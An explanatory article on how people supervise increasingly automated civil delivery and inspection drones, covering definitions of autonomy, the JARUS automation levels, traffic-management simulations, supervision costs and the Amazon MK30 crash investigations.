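# Human supervision of increasingly automated civil unmanned aircraft

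## Civil unmanned aircraft and the people who supervise them

A civil unmanned aircraft is a non-military aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. Surveyors, power companies, police forces and delivery firms fly them, and most are small, battery-powered machines that people call drones. The aircraft is one part of an unmanned aircraft system (UAS). The system also includes a ground control station, which may be a handheld controller or a desk with screens; a command link, the radio or network connection that carries commands to the aircraft and its status back; and ground software that plans routes and tracks the fleet. An onboard autopilot uses satellite positioning and motion sensors to adjust the motors many times a second.

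The remote pilot is the person who is responsible for a flight under the rules and can command the aircraft from the ground. On a simple flight, the remote pilot keeps the drone in view and steers it by hand. Delivery drones mostly fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the remote pilot cannot see the aircraft with the naked eye and instead watches a screen and occasionally intervenes. Job titles vary between companies and rulebooks (the proposed US Part 108 rule has its own), so "supervisor" here means anyone who oversees automated aircraft and can intervene.

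### One delivery flight

Companies divide the work differently, but a simplified flight shows the general pattern. A customer orders medicine from a pharmacy four kilometres away. Software checks that the address is inside the service area and that the box is light enough, picks a charged aircraft, and calculates a route around tall buildings and closed airspace. People set the software's limits in advance, such as the edge of the service area and the strongest wind in which an aircraft may launch, but they do not draw the route.

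An employee attaches the box. The aircraft tests its own motors, battery and navigation, and ground staff look for damage that the self-test can miss. The remote pilot, who may be in another city, then releases the flight, unless the pilot has already given the software permission to release any flight that passes its checks.

The autopilot flies the take-off, climb and cruise while the supervisor follows the flight on a screen. In this phase, the supervisor mainly deals with unplanned events, especially encounters with other aircraft. Detect and avoid is the task of finding those aircraft and keeping clear of them. Sensors and software can do it, or a person, or both together. According to the *Meeting Summary* (2025) of the m:N Working Group, a group of government, industry and academic specialists in multi-aircraft operations, pilots in command did this task themselves in trials that Oregon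 State University ran with the delivery company Wing. They monitored a display of the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and they also dealt with bad weather. If a low-flying helicopter crosses the route of the drone carrying medicine, a pilot in that role sees the two symbols converge on the display and orders the drone to hold, descend or return.

If the command link fails, the supervisor can no longer command the aircraft. It carries out a contingency procedure that people set before the flight, such as returning to base or landing at a reserved spot. The supervisor still has work on the ground, such as warning colleagues or telephoning air traffic control.

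If the link stays intact, the aircraft flies to the address, where a camera and software check that the drop point is clear. It then lowers the box on a line. If a dog is standing underneath, the software holds the drop and, depending on the company, waits, abandons the delivery or shows the image to a person. The aircraft flies back and lands by itself. Staff change the battery, inspect the aircraft and decide whether it goes out again.

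### Automatic and autonomous flight

Whether this flight counts as autonomous depends on the definition used. *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), an online FAQ entry from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines an autonomous drone as one that can fly safely without a pilot's intervention because artificial intelligence enables it to cope with all kinds of unforeseen emergencies. An automatic drone flies a route that the operator defined before the flight, and the remote pilot has to take control in situations the drone wasn't programmed to handle.

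A workable distinction is that automatic flight follows a plan fixed beforehand and relies on a person for anything the plan does not cover, while in autonomous flight the system handles unforeseen events itself. The medicine delivery was automatic, because a person dealt with the helicopter, which was not in the plan.

EU law draws the line elsewhere. In Article 2(17) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), an autonomous operation is one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". EASA's test concerns what the aircraft can do. The Commission's test concerns what the pilot can do. The two come apart in half of the possible cases:

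| | The pilot can intervene | The pilot cannot intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **The aircraft needs a pilot for unforeseen events** | Automatic for EASA; not autonomous under the Regulation | Automatic for EASA; autonomous on the Regulation's literal wording |
| **The aircraft copes by itself** | Autonomous for EASA; not autonomous under the Regulation | Autonomous under both |

A very capable drone with a working command link and a pilot who never touches the controls belongs in the bottom left cell. A cheap drone that follows stored waypoints with its radio switched off belongs in the top right cell, which is the dangerous one because help is necessary and nobody can give it. A link failure moves a flight from the left column to the right within a second without making the aircraft any more capable. The drafters probably did not mean every such failure to turn an ordinary delivery into an autonomous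 operation, but the wording alone does not rule it out, and the classification has legal consequences for operators in Europe.

The distinction between "not needed" and "not possible" also affects what evidence is required. An inspector can establish that a pilot is unable to intervene by examining the link and the controls. Proving that a pilot is unnecessary requires showing how the aircraft behaves in rare situations, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Removing the controls is easy, but it does not show that the aircraft can fly competently without a pilot.

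### Grading automation function by function

Both definitions treat a flight as a whole, but in the delivery example the software did nearly all of the navigation and little of the traffic avoidance. Specialists had made this point for years. In *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for an international panel on remotely piloted aircraft, Shively (2017) complained of confusion over both terms and proposed describing automation by the specific system, task and context. He also recommended that the panel leave autonomous operations out of its scope.

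The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a body in which national aviation authorities work out common recommendations for drones, took up the task. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, offered regulators a standard way to assess the automation of each function and its effect on safety. The method has six levels. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, a summary on a trade website, illustrates them with a single function, the control of airspeed:

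| Level | Who does what | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | The person does everything | The pilot works the throttle without any airspeed reading |
| 1, assisted operation | The machine supplies information or other limited help | A display gives the airspeed and its limits; the pilot adjusts the throttle |
| 2, task reduction | The person leads and the machine takes over part of the work | The pilot commands an airspeed; the machine sets the throttle |
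| 3, supervised automation | The machine leads; the person watches continuously and can intervene | The machine chooses the airspeed while the pilot supervises |
| 4, manage by exception | The machine works alone and raises an alert; the person need not watch but must be available | The machine chooses the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it breaches preset limits |
| 5, full automation | The machine does the whole function; the person normally cannot intervene in real time | Nobody on the ground monitors or adjusts the airspeed |

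A level of automation applies only within an operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the function, such as certain winds or a certain kind of terrain. A regulator cannot use the level to assess the function outside that domain.

In the medicine delivery, different functions fall at different levels of the scale. Airspeed control is probably at level 4, since no supervisor follows it and an alert appears if the airspeed strays. Detect and avoid, as the pilots did it in the Wing trials, looks like level 1, because a display shows positions and a person judges the conflict. It would be at level 3 if the software had started the descent while the pilot watched. The response to a lost link has to work at level 5, whatever the level of the other functions, because no one can command the aircraft. The table does not show that levels 3 and 4 both depend on a person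 who can act, so when the link drops, any in-flight function at those levels either runs unsupervised or is replaced by the contingency procedure.

The automation levels of individual functions do not add up to a level for the whole aircraft. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) warns that talk of levels can oversimplify, since engineers automate functions and then build them into a system that someone still has to evaluate as a whole. The paper also groups level 3 in two different ways. When classifying airspace, it puts levels 3 and 4 together as "machine-aided", between "legacy" (0 to 2) and "automated" (5). When discussing the future of air traffic, it treats levels 0 to 3 as centred on people and levels 4 and 5 as centred on systems. The division between levels 3 and 4 is more useful for studying supervision, because that is where the person stops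 watching and starts waiting for an alert. JARUS suggests measuring this waiting by counting the requests for a human takeover per hour of operation. A high rate means that the function is not very resilient.

Other bodies have arrived at similar schemes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also holds, in a safety framework for aircraft automation, that any discussion must specify the tasks and how far each is automated. Its "assistive" automation cannot perform the task without the pilot. "Supervised" automation can, but the pilot must monitor it for unwanted behaviour. *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)*, a final draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also has six levels, based on how roles are divided between human and machine.

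The levels grade how people and machines share a task, which is a matter of degree. A pilot who sets an airspeed and a pilot who waits for an airspeed alert are doing different jobs, even though neither drone is autonomous. A commentary in eVTOL News, a trade publication on electric aircraft, argues that "autonomous" is a binary word because an actor either does a given task alone or has supervision. This is a fair point about the word, but not a reason to reject levels that grade how a task is shared. JARUS comes close to the same view of the word, since according to EU Drone Port it wants to reserve "autonomy" for systems that operate entirely without human intervention.

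### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a supervisor's role by its position relative to the control loop, the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. When a drone has to avoid a helicopter, for example, a person in the loop must approve the descent that the software proposes before the drone begins it. With a person on the loop, the drone descends at once while the pilot watches and can stop it. A person over the loop sets limits in advance, such as the minimum distance from other aircraft, and is told about the helicopter only if the software finds no manoeuvre within those limits.

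The positions differ most when the person does nothing. If the pilot is looking away, a drone with the pilot in the loop keeps flying towards the helicopter, while a drone with the pilot on the loop descends, whether or not it should. A person over the loop may never learn about the helicopter.

"On the loop" corresponds to JARUS level 3 and "over the loop" roughly to level 4. "Over the loop" is the least standard of these terms and is easy to confuse with "off the loop", which EU Drone Port uses for control with no human monitoring. One supervisor can hold different positions at the same time, for example over the loop for airspeed and in the loop for a doubtful drop point. At the meeting that the m:N Working Group summarised, Chris Lyman of the US Army described these roles as changing with the mission.

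The field uses ratios to describe how many aircraft a person oversees. In a 1:1 operation, one person oversees one aircraft. In a 1:N operation, one person oversees N aircraft, and in an m:N operation, a team of m people shares N aircraft. Team members can pass aircraft to one another during flight, which distinguishes an m:N operation from several 1:N desks in one room. Mike Politowicz, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, told the same meeting that Langley plans to have supervisors hand an "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague, so that one person can concentrate on it.

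If three people share 30 drones equally, each supervises ten. If one of them hands over nine drones to deal with a faulty one, the other two have 29 between them, or 14 to 15 each. The overall ratio is still 3:30. A permitted ratio therefore doesn't determine how many aircraft each person supervises at a given moment, or whether that person is in, on or over the loop for each aircraft.

### A forecast and a norm

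People who say that drones will always need human supervision may be predicting that safe flight will continue to depend on people, or arguing that rules should continue to require them. These claims are easily confused. JARUS, for example, thinks it likely that some safety-related functions "may never be fully autonomous", and its example is being responsible for the safety of an operation. That is an odd item to list beside detect and avoid. Better sensors can help a drone detect helicopters, but people assign responsibility, and no flight test can show that a drone has acquired it. The example therefore supports requiring human supervision, but not the prediction that safe flight will always depend on it.

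Operators can record how often supervisors intervene, and investigators can assess whether each intervention prevented harm, made no difference or caused the problem. If useful interventions become extremely rare across a wide range of conditions, that would be evidence against the forecast, at least for those conditions.

Whether the norm holds depends on what the requirement is for. The Commission's regulation starts from the principle that drone operations should be as safe as those in manned aviation, and *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), a British law-reform report, aims for safety equivalent to that of crewed flight. If equal safety is the only purpose, the norm holds only if the forecast does, since an aircraft that is just as safe unattended would серve that purpose. The norm can hold even if the forecast fails if the requirement is also meant to ensure that somebody answers for the flight.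 But accountability alone does not require a person at a screen with the power to intervene, as the norm's defenders may want, because a company director can answer for a thousand flights without watching any of them.

The forecast could also be right even if a particular rule is wrong. People might remain indispensable for inspecting aircraft and setting weather limits, but a rule requiring one pilot per drone would still assign them to the wrong task. Either claim can be tested only if it specifies a function and the flight conditions. For example, a drone may need a person to keep it clear of helicopters near a hospital but no one to hold its airspeed.

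## Why more of the flight is being automated

The software that flew the medicine delivery already did most of what a pilot used to do in the air. Engineers automated these tasks at different times and for different reasons. The autopilot controlled the motors from the start because nobody can set the speeds of four rotors by hand many times a second. Coordination between delivery companies moved to software only when they began to fly over the same suburbs. Greater automation is now official policy in the United States. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026), a strategy for the years to 2030, describes automation as the main force changing the industry, with the aim of simplifying operations and reducing "reliance on individual decisions and actions".

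### Eight functions that have moved to software

Designs vary between companies, but the usual division of work looks like this:

| Function | What goes in | What the software does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers | Adjusts each motor to keep the aircraft level or at the commanded tilt | Nothing in normal flight |
| Navigation | Satellite position, air pressure, sometimes camera images | Steers along the route and corrects for wind | Orders a hold, a return or a landing |
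| Route planning | Address, terrain, buildings, closed airspace, wind, battery charge | Calculates a route that leaves enough charge in reserve | Sets the limits and deals with requests that the software rejects |
| Separation between drones | Flight plans from other operators | Finds overlaps and changes the route or take-off time | Deals with aircraft that leave their plans |
| Detect and avoid | Position broadcasts from other aircraft; radar, cameras or microphones | Displays the traffic, recommends a manoeuvre or flies it | Anything from the whole judgement to watching |
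| Health checks | Battery voltage, motor current, vibration, navigation errors | Blocks the take-off or starts a contingency procedure if a reading is out of limits | Looks for damage that the sensors miss; makes repairs |
| Landing | Position, height, camera image of the landing spot | Lines up, checks that the spot is clear and descends | Chooses the landing spots and judges doubtful images |
| Dispatch from an unattended dock | A schedule or alarm, local weather, state of the dock and aircraft | Opens the dock, launches, recovers and recharges the aircraft | Approves the flight, or the conditions for flying without approval; visits for maintenance |

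Delay on the command link is one reason stabilisation and navigation run on board. A pilot who steers by video sees where the drone was a moment ago, and each correction takes time to travel back. If the round trip takes half a second, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time, not counting the pilot's reaction time. A gust can upset a small drone in less time than that. The delay matters much less for an order such as "hold" or "return", because the on-board system keeps the aircraft stable while the order is on its way.

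Some operators don't want to give up direct control. Under a proposed US rule, staff would give high-level commands through automated systems. Industry groups and numerous operators warned that this effectively ruled out traditional piloting, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Their objection makes more sense for work such as inspecting a storm-damaged bridge, where the pilot decides what to look at next, than for a delivery drone that repeats similar routes all day.

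A cracked propeller may vibrate enough to fail a health check, or it may seem normal until it breaks. Missed faults like this matter more with unattended docks, which are weatherproof boxes that shelter, charge and launch a drone with no staff on site. If an alarm goes off at an electricity substation at night, the dock checks the wind, the drone tests itself, and a supervisor in another city approves the flight without anyone inspecting the aircraft in person. Cameras in the dock can replace part of that inspection. If the lid jams while the drone is in the air, the drone has to land somewhere else and somebody has to drive out to it.

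### Flying beyond sight

A pilot who can see the drone and the sky around it can keep it away from a helicopter without special equipment. Once the drone is out of sight, the operator needs either sensors or visual observers, people stationed along the route to watch for other aircraft. Observers are expensive over long distances. If one observer can cover two kilometres of a pipeline, a 20-kilometre inspection needs ten.

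Global Aerospace (2026), an aviation insurer, argues that networks of visual observers and manual coordination have worked well under individual US permissions but will not scale. Crassidis, a mechanical engineer who studies drones, goes further in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule*. He thinks many uses beyond the operator's sight, including long inspections and widespread package delivery, will need fully autonomous aircraft. He probably overstates the need for full autonomy. Replacing ten observers requires reliable detection of other aircraft, but one person could still monitor the detected aircraft on a screen.

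A receiver is enough to detect an aircraft that broadcasts its position, but detecting one that doesn't takes radar, cameras or microphones, along with software that can tell a distant helicopter from a bird. Slow human reactions are another reason to automate the response. An undistracted pilot takes 12.5 seconds on average to react to another aircraft, according to a US Navy study cited in the FAA's *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye*.

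### Separating drones before take-off

Aviation specialists divide collision prevention into three layers, as *Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) explains. In the first, strategic deconfliction, planners remove conflicts before departure. In the second, a pilot or system keeps the aircraft a minimum distance from hazards during the flight. The third, collision avoidance, is the last resort. Drone companies have automated the planning layer quickly because it involves other drones, whose operators can all agree to share their plans.

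In 2024, drone operators sometimes still coordinated nearby flights by calling or texting one another, as the delivery company Zipline explained in The Robot Report's *FAA allows Wing and Zipline to take BVLOS flights over Dallas* (2024). Two companies can manage that, but ten companies in one city form 45 pairs, and every pair may need to talk about flights that last only a few minutes. Traffic was also growing, with worldwide commercial drone deliveries rising from nearly half a million in 2021 to about 875,000 in 2022, according to *Drone deliveries are developing, but challenges remain* (2023), an article from the consulting firm McKinsey.

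The replacement is unmanned traffic management (UTM), a set of services through which operators' computers exchange flight plans. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works under an ASTM International standard. An operator describes each flight as a chain of four-dimensional volumes, which are blocks of airspace with start and end times, such as one over a supermarket from 14:02 to 14:03. Two plans conflict if their blocks share at least one point and their times overlap. The software must then change one of the plans, perhaps by moving the route or delaying the take-off. Drones do not have to follow their plans perfectly, and the usual minimum for staying inside the volumes is 95%.

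After take-off, a conformance monitoring service compares the drone's position with its flight plan. If the drone strays, the service marks out the airspace where it may now be and shares this with other operators. Their staff or software then have to keep their aircraft out of the way.

The exchange now works in commercial service. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service for simultaneous operations* (2026) gives self-reported figures from Wing and Flytrex, another delivery company. In January and February 2026, they flew about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at two places near Dallas without coordinating manually. Their flights overlapped on 30 of the 31 active days, and they reported no airspace conflicts. If "conflict" means overlapping plans, the result mainly shows that the software worked as intended. Even if it means dangerous encounters,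 zero in 8,000 flights is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700.

### What the simulations found

Serious accidents should be rare, so researchers use simulation to study them. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran more than 450,000 simulations, equal to 94 million flight hours, in work that informed the proposed US rule. The simulated traffic included package and medical deliveries over dense cities, with deviations caused by people, weather and malfunctions. APL reported that strategic deconfliction had to be universal, because most of the benefit disappeared if even 25% of operators opted out. It also reported that conformance monitoring was indispensable for detecting drones that left their planned paths.

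In *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, Evans, Egorov Nova and colleagues (2023), researchers from Airbus and APL, describe the method in more detail and give a less drastic figure for opting out. They ran separate simulations of simple out-and-back flights spread evenly over a 25-by-25-kilometre square and a realistic mixture of deliveries, inspections and other flights over a 5-by-5-kilometre part of Denver. The program planned a route for each flight, surrounded it with volumes of airspace and calculated the shortest take-off delay that avoided every plan already approved. It then simulated the flights with random errors in speed, heading and altitude.

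Collisions were too rare to count reliably in every run, so the team estimated collisions from near encounters. They counted how often two drones came within 42.5 metres of each other horizontally, then multiplied that count by the share of such encounters that had ended in a collision (a gap of under 3 metres) when nobody coordinated the traffic. That share was 17.6% in the simple setting.

When every flight took part, strategic deconfliction cut collisions between drones by about 99% in both settings, and the percentage hardly changed as traffic grew. When participation dropped to 75%, the safety benefit fell by 25% in the simple setting and by 41% in Denver, leaving about 26 and 42, respectively, of every 100 collisions in uncoordinated traffic. The Denver result is close to what simple probability suggests. If three-quarters of flights take part at random, both drones have shared their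 plans in only 56% of pairs, which leaves 44% unprotected.

In the paper, most of the benefit remained, contrary to APL's summary, although collisions were still 26 to 42 times as frequent as with full participation. APL's summary covers a larger programme of simulations, so its stronger wording may rest on other runs. Either way, the finding supports making participation compulsory, because a careful operator can't protect its drones from a nearby operator that shares no information.

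The 99% figure applies only to collisions between drones. Evans and colleagues did not simulate crewed aircraft, weather or closed airspace, and their drones strayed because of small navigation errors, not a failed motor or a pilot's mistake. This may be why raising conformance from 95% to 99% made little difference in their results, while APL, which included malfunctions, found monitoring indispensable.

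Xue and colleagues, who work mainly at NASA, calculated how often flights can leave their plans without making collisions too likely. In one of their cases, the chance of a collision is one in 10,000 without deconfliction and the target is one in 10 million. Their formula then allows about one flight in 45,000 to leave its plan at ten flights an hour, but only about one in 5 million at 100 flights an hour. These limits are pessimistic, because the formula treats the whole benefit of deconfliction as lost once any flight's plan becomes invalid and treats every pair of flights as independent. It is still plausible that the limit tightens as traffic grows, since a stray drone then has more aircraft to hit.

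Beyond those limits, conformance monitoring has to prevent the conflicts that planning does not. The calculation is optimistic about this because it assumes that the warning goes out and the other drones get clear without delay, while a person in that chain adds seconds. FAA (2021) slides on an earlier series of traffic tests already listed both operators' limited ability to respond to conflicts and problems with human response times. Denser traffic therefore creates pressure to automate the response in flight as well as the planning. An analysis in Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, also distinguishes between the two, noting that the planning layer may work as intended and still leave a conflict in the air.

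### What a supervisor costs

The labour cost of supervising each delivery is the supervisor's hourly wage divided by the product of the number of aircraft each person oversees and the number of deliveries each aircraft makes in an hour. The following illustrative example assumes that a supervisor costs $40 an hour and that each aircraft makes three deliveries an hour.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Deliveries per hour | Supervision cost per delivery |
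|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $13.33 |
| 2 | 6 | $6.67 |
| 5 | 15 | $2.67 |
| 20 | 60 | $0.67 |
| 100 | 300 | $0.13 |
| No supervisor | – | $0 |

Giving a supervisor a second aircraft saves $6.67 a delivery, while removing the only supervisor of 100 aircraft saves 13 cents. Companies therefore have a strong financial incentive to use fewer supervisors, but only a weak one to eliminate them. With one supervisor per 100 aircraft, supervising all 875,000 drone deliveries of 2022 would have cost about $117,000. A company would probably spend more than that proving to a regulator that an aircraft can handle every emergency on its own.

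The example assumes that there is enough work to keep all the aircraft flying. A village pharmacy with two drones and its own supervisor pays at least $6.67 per delivery for supervision, however capable the software is. Drones in docks may fly even less. If a drone flies one patrol per eight-hour shift, supervising that patrol costs $320 when the supervisor covers only that site and $8 when the supervisor covers 40 such sites. Pooling sites in one control room removes most of the cost, but the remaining $8 per patrol is a stronger reason to do without a supervisor than the 13 cents per delivery at 1:100. Loading can cost more than supervision. An employee who costs $20 an hour and loads 15 boxes in that time adds $1.33 to each delivery, ten times the cost of supervision at 1:100.

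Published estimates point the same way. McKinsey's *Drones take to the sky, potentially disrupting last-mile delivery*, which the press reported in 2023, estimated that a single delivery cost about $13.50, with labour making up as much as 95% of the total. With 20 drones per operator, this fell to between $1.50 and $2. The $13.50 figure is close to the example's $13.33 only by coincidence, because McKinsey included the aircraft, energy and maintenance. It also assumed that each drone had its own pilot and a visual observer to watch the airspace, although sometimes one person did both jobs. Part of the predicted saving therefore came from removing observers rather than from the 20:1 ratio.

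If labour was $12.83 of McKinsey's original $13.50, spreading it over 20 drones reduces it to 64 cents, and the other 67 cents brings the total to $1.31. McKinsey's range starts at $1.50, so its model presumably included labour that does not fall as each supervisor handles more drones, or extra spending on automation. At that price, delivery by drone cost roughly as much as delivery by van. Talking Logistics' *How Much Would You Pay for Drone Delivery?* (2024) gives McKinsey's figure for a van carrying 100 orders as $1.90 a package. There is therefore little commercial reason to insist on one supervisor per 100 drones, let alone on no supervisor.

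Deloitte's *Future of last mile drone delivery* cites less optimistic estimates, in which the cost falls from $60 a parcel in 2020 to $4 in 2030. The difference between $4 and McKinsey's $2 is many times larger than the 13 cents that would be saved by removing the last supervisor. All of these numbers come from forecasts, and audited accounts from a large delivery fleet would be much better evidence.

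### What operators say limits their growth

Operators have discussed the cost of staffing. An interviewee in Robotics & Automation News (2025) explained that flights beyond the pilot's sight had required one pilot per aircraft unless the operator also held a permission for several aircraft, and that the pilot's salary raised the price of each delivery. Matternet, a delivery company, had used a target of 20 aircraft per pilot in its cost models since at least 2023. But its founder, Andreas Raptopoulos, told DroneDJ in *One pilot for 20 delivery drones?* that the ratio was "not the only area required" to make delivery economical.

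By 2026 the industry's public complaints were more about regulation. Zipline's chief executive, Keller Cliffton, said in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that uncertainty about the rules would be the fastest way to freeze private investment. He was speaking at an event held by an industry association that wanted the US rule quickly, so he had a reason to blame regulation. But the uncertainty was real. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final text had been under federal review since July and was due by 7 December 2026. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* expected the rule to be only a starting point for reaching commercial scale.

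Regulation can push operators towards automation. Under the older US approach, as Global Aerospace describes it, an operator showed that a particular mission was safe, often by adding observers and procedures. The proposed rule would require evidence that the whole system performs reliably, including detect-and-avoid equipment with measurable results. An engineer can test a sensor against thousands of recorded encounters and give the regulator its failure rate. Measuring the failure rate of a line of observers with radios is much harder, even if they are good at their job.

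## Why a person is still needed, and whether that will last

An engineer can measure a sensor's failure rate only in situations that somebody thought to test. Most arguments for keeping a person involved start from the situations that nobody tested. Some of them justify a pilot who can take the controls, while others justify only somebody who can stop a fleet or be held responsible for it afterwards. Each argument also depends on a condition that could change, and in a few cases is already changing.

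### Events outside the design

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The independent search site NTSB Reports (2025) republishes the factual report on the first drone by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents. Together with the NTSB Reports (2025) page on the second drone, it gives this sequence:

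| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a work site about 2 km from Amazon's delivery centre |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 60 m above the ground, some 45 m short of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
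| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to drop from about 60 m |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends, some 50 m beyond the crane |

The planned route ran about 60 metres above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached about the same height. Amazon's crews scanned the area each morning and again around midday, so a crane that went up just after the morning scan could stand unrecorded for about five hours. The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause. According to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, Amazon's own review found no system fault, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. Every component may have worked as designed but relied on a survey of the neighbourhood that was nearly three hours out of date.

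A supervisor who relied on that survey had no reason to stop the first drone, but might have been able to stop the second. The second drone departed seven minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data ended, and flew for another 99 seconds before it began to drop. The NTSB's reports don't record what Amazon's staff saw in that time. But if the live feed ended when the recorded data did, the first drone had disappeared mid-route, and anyone with the authority to hold launches had both a reason and the time to do it. The crane operator had felt the first impact, stopped work and was still assessing the strike when the second drone arrived, so a telephone call from the work site to Amazon would have been enough to stop the second flight.

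This reason for keeping a person no longer applies to a given area and type of aircraft once unsupervised flights handle unplanned events at least as well as supervised ones. Proving this takes many flights, since an operator needs about three million without a serious accident to show with 95% confidence that such accidents happen less than once in a million flights. Wing and Zipline together had completed more than two million deliveries worldwide by late 2025, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Software updates make the proof harder, because flights under the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

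### Faults that hit a whole fleet

An update caused two earlier MK30 crashes at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, a drone that had dropped a package at a dummy house was coming in to land. At 66 metres it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 56 metres. According to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures height by bouncing laser pulses off the ground, indicated that the drones had already landed, so the software shut the motors down.

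The NTSB's probable cause, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. The update and the false altitude are well established, but it is less certain what triggered the error and whether rain played a part. Bloomberg reported light rain and, citing NTSB documents, wrote that the update had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, and the probable cause doesn't mention rain.

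The previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches that closed on contact with the ground. Its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a single false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors. Amazon had removed the switches from the MK30. The company called Bloomberg's account misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate their function. It also said it now combines several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

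No supervisor could have saved either drone after its motors stopped, because an object falls 66 metres in about 3.7 seconds. In the four minutes between the crashes, a supervisor who saw the first drone fall could have held the second in the air or sent it to empty ground. That would have protected people below, but not necessarily the drone, which would still have had to land using the same altitude software. Stopping launches would have done more good, because it would have protected every aircraft still on the ground.

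After a single unexplained crash, it makes sense to hold the fleet for an hour, even though some deliveries will be late, because the next flight may be far more likely to crash than usual. Suppose a drone normally crashes once in 10,000 flights, and one unexplained crash in ten comes from a shared fault that will also bring down the next drone. The risk to the next flight is then about one in ten, a thousand times the usual figure.

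A person isn't essential for stopping a fleet, because software can freeze launches after any unexplained loss. Operators can also limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few aircraft at a time. Restarting is harder, because somebody has to find out what went wrong and judge whether the repair works. The FAA approved Amazon's updates, including changes to altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025, nearly three months after the crashes. Software could therefore soon take over stopping a fleet, but a person will still be needed to release it again until a system can diagnose faults in its own design.

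### Aircraft that broadcast nothing

An aircraft without a transmitter, such as an old crop-duster, does not appear on a display of broadcast positions like the one in the Wing trials. A supervisor at a desk cannot help prevent a collision with it unless someone else reports it, such as an observer beside the route or a hospital that phones before its helicopter leaves.

People who can see the sky also miss things. On 29 January 2025, a mid-air collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington killed 67 people. According to the television station KEYT, the NTSB's final report criticised, among other things, an overreliance on pilots looking out for other aircraft. Those pilots were trained and were flying at night, so the collision doesn't show how well an observer beside a pipeline would perform by day, but it does suggest that eyesight is a weak last defence.

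Observers are no longer needed where every crewed aircraft has to transmit its position, or where sensors detect non-transmitting aircraft at least as reliably as observers do. The proposed US rule would let some operators stop using observers before either condition is met. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule would require drones to detect non-transmitting aircraft only in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. CSIS objects that population density indicates how many people a falling drone might hit, not how many aircraft fly low in the same place. Crop-dusters, for example, work over nearly empty country, where an operator could dismiss its observers without replacing them with sensors. Who should give way when a drone meets such an aircraft is also disputed.

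### Coordination, landing places and answerability

DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that police and a hazardous-materials team from Phoenix went to the scene after the Tolleson collisions. A battery had broken loose and caught fire. Firefighters at such a scene need to know what is burning and whether more aircraft are on the way. Air traffic controllers have similar questions when a drone strays towards an airport, and at present they usually ask a person.

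Software can take over the routine part of the human contact's job. If a fire service can close a block of airspace electronically, traffic software can reroute every connected drone before anyone makes a call. A human contact will be needed until every controller, police force and fire service along the routes, including the least equipped, has such a connection and trusts it enough to send a helicopter in without calling first. Until then, one person with authority over the fleet can take the calls for a whole city, without needing flight controls.

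On some aircraft, software already chooses where to land in an emergency. According to FLYING, Amazon's MK30 drone switches to vertical flight and scans its surroundings for a clear spot. In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. It then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", with damaged propellers and no reported injuries.

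Finding a clear spot to land is a problem of perception, but choosing between a flat roof, an empty school playground and the verge of a busy road also means deciding how much risk to impose on strangers. People can make that decision months before the flight by ranking the surfaces on which an aircraft may land. A supervisor no longer needs to make it during the flight once the operator has written down the ranking, the regulator has accepted it, and the software applies it at least as consistently as staff would.

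Hazards can conflict in ways that such a ranking does not cover. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test of the MK30's contingency landing at Pendleton on 21 February 2025. The testers put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. After coming to rest on the ground, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

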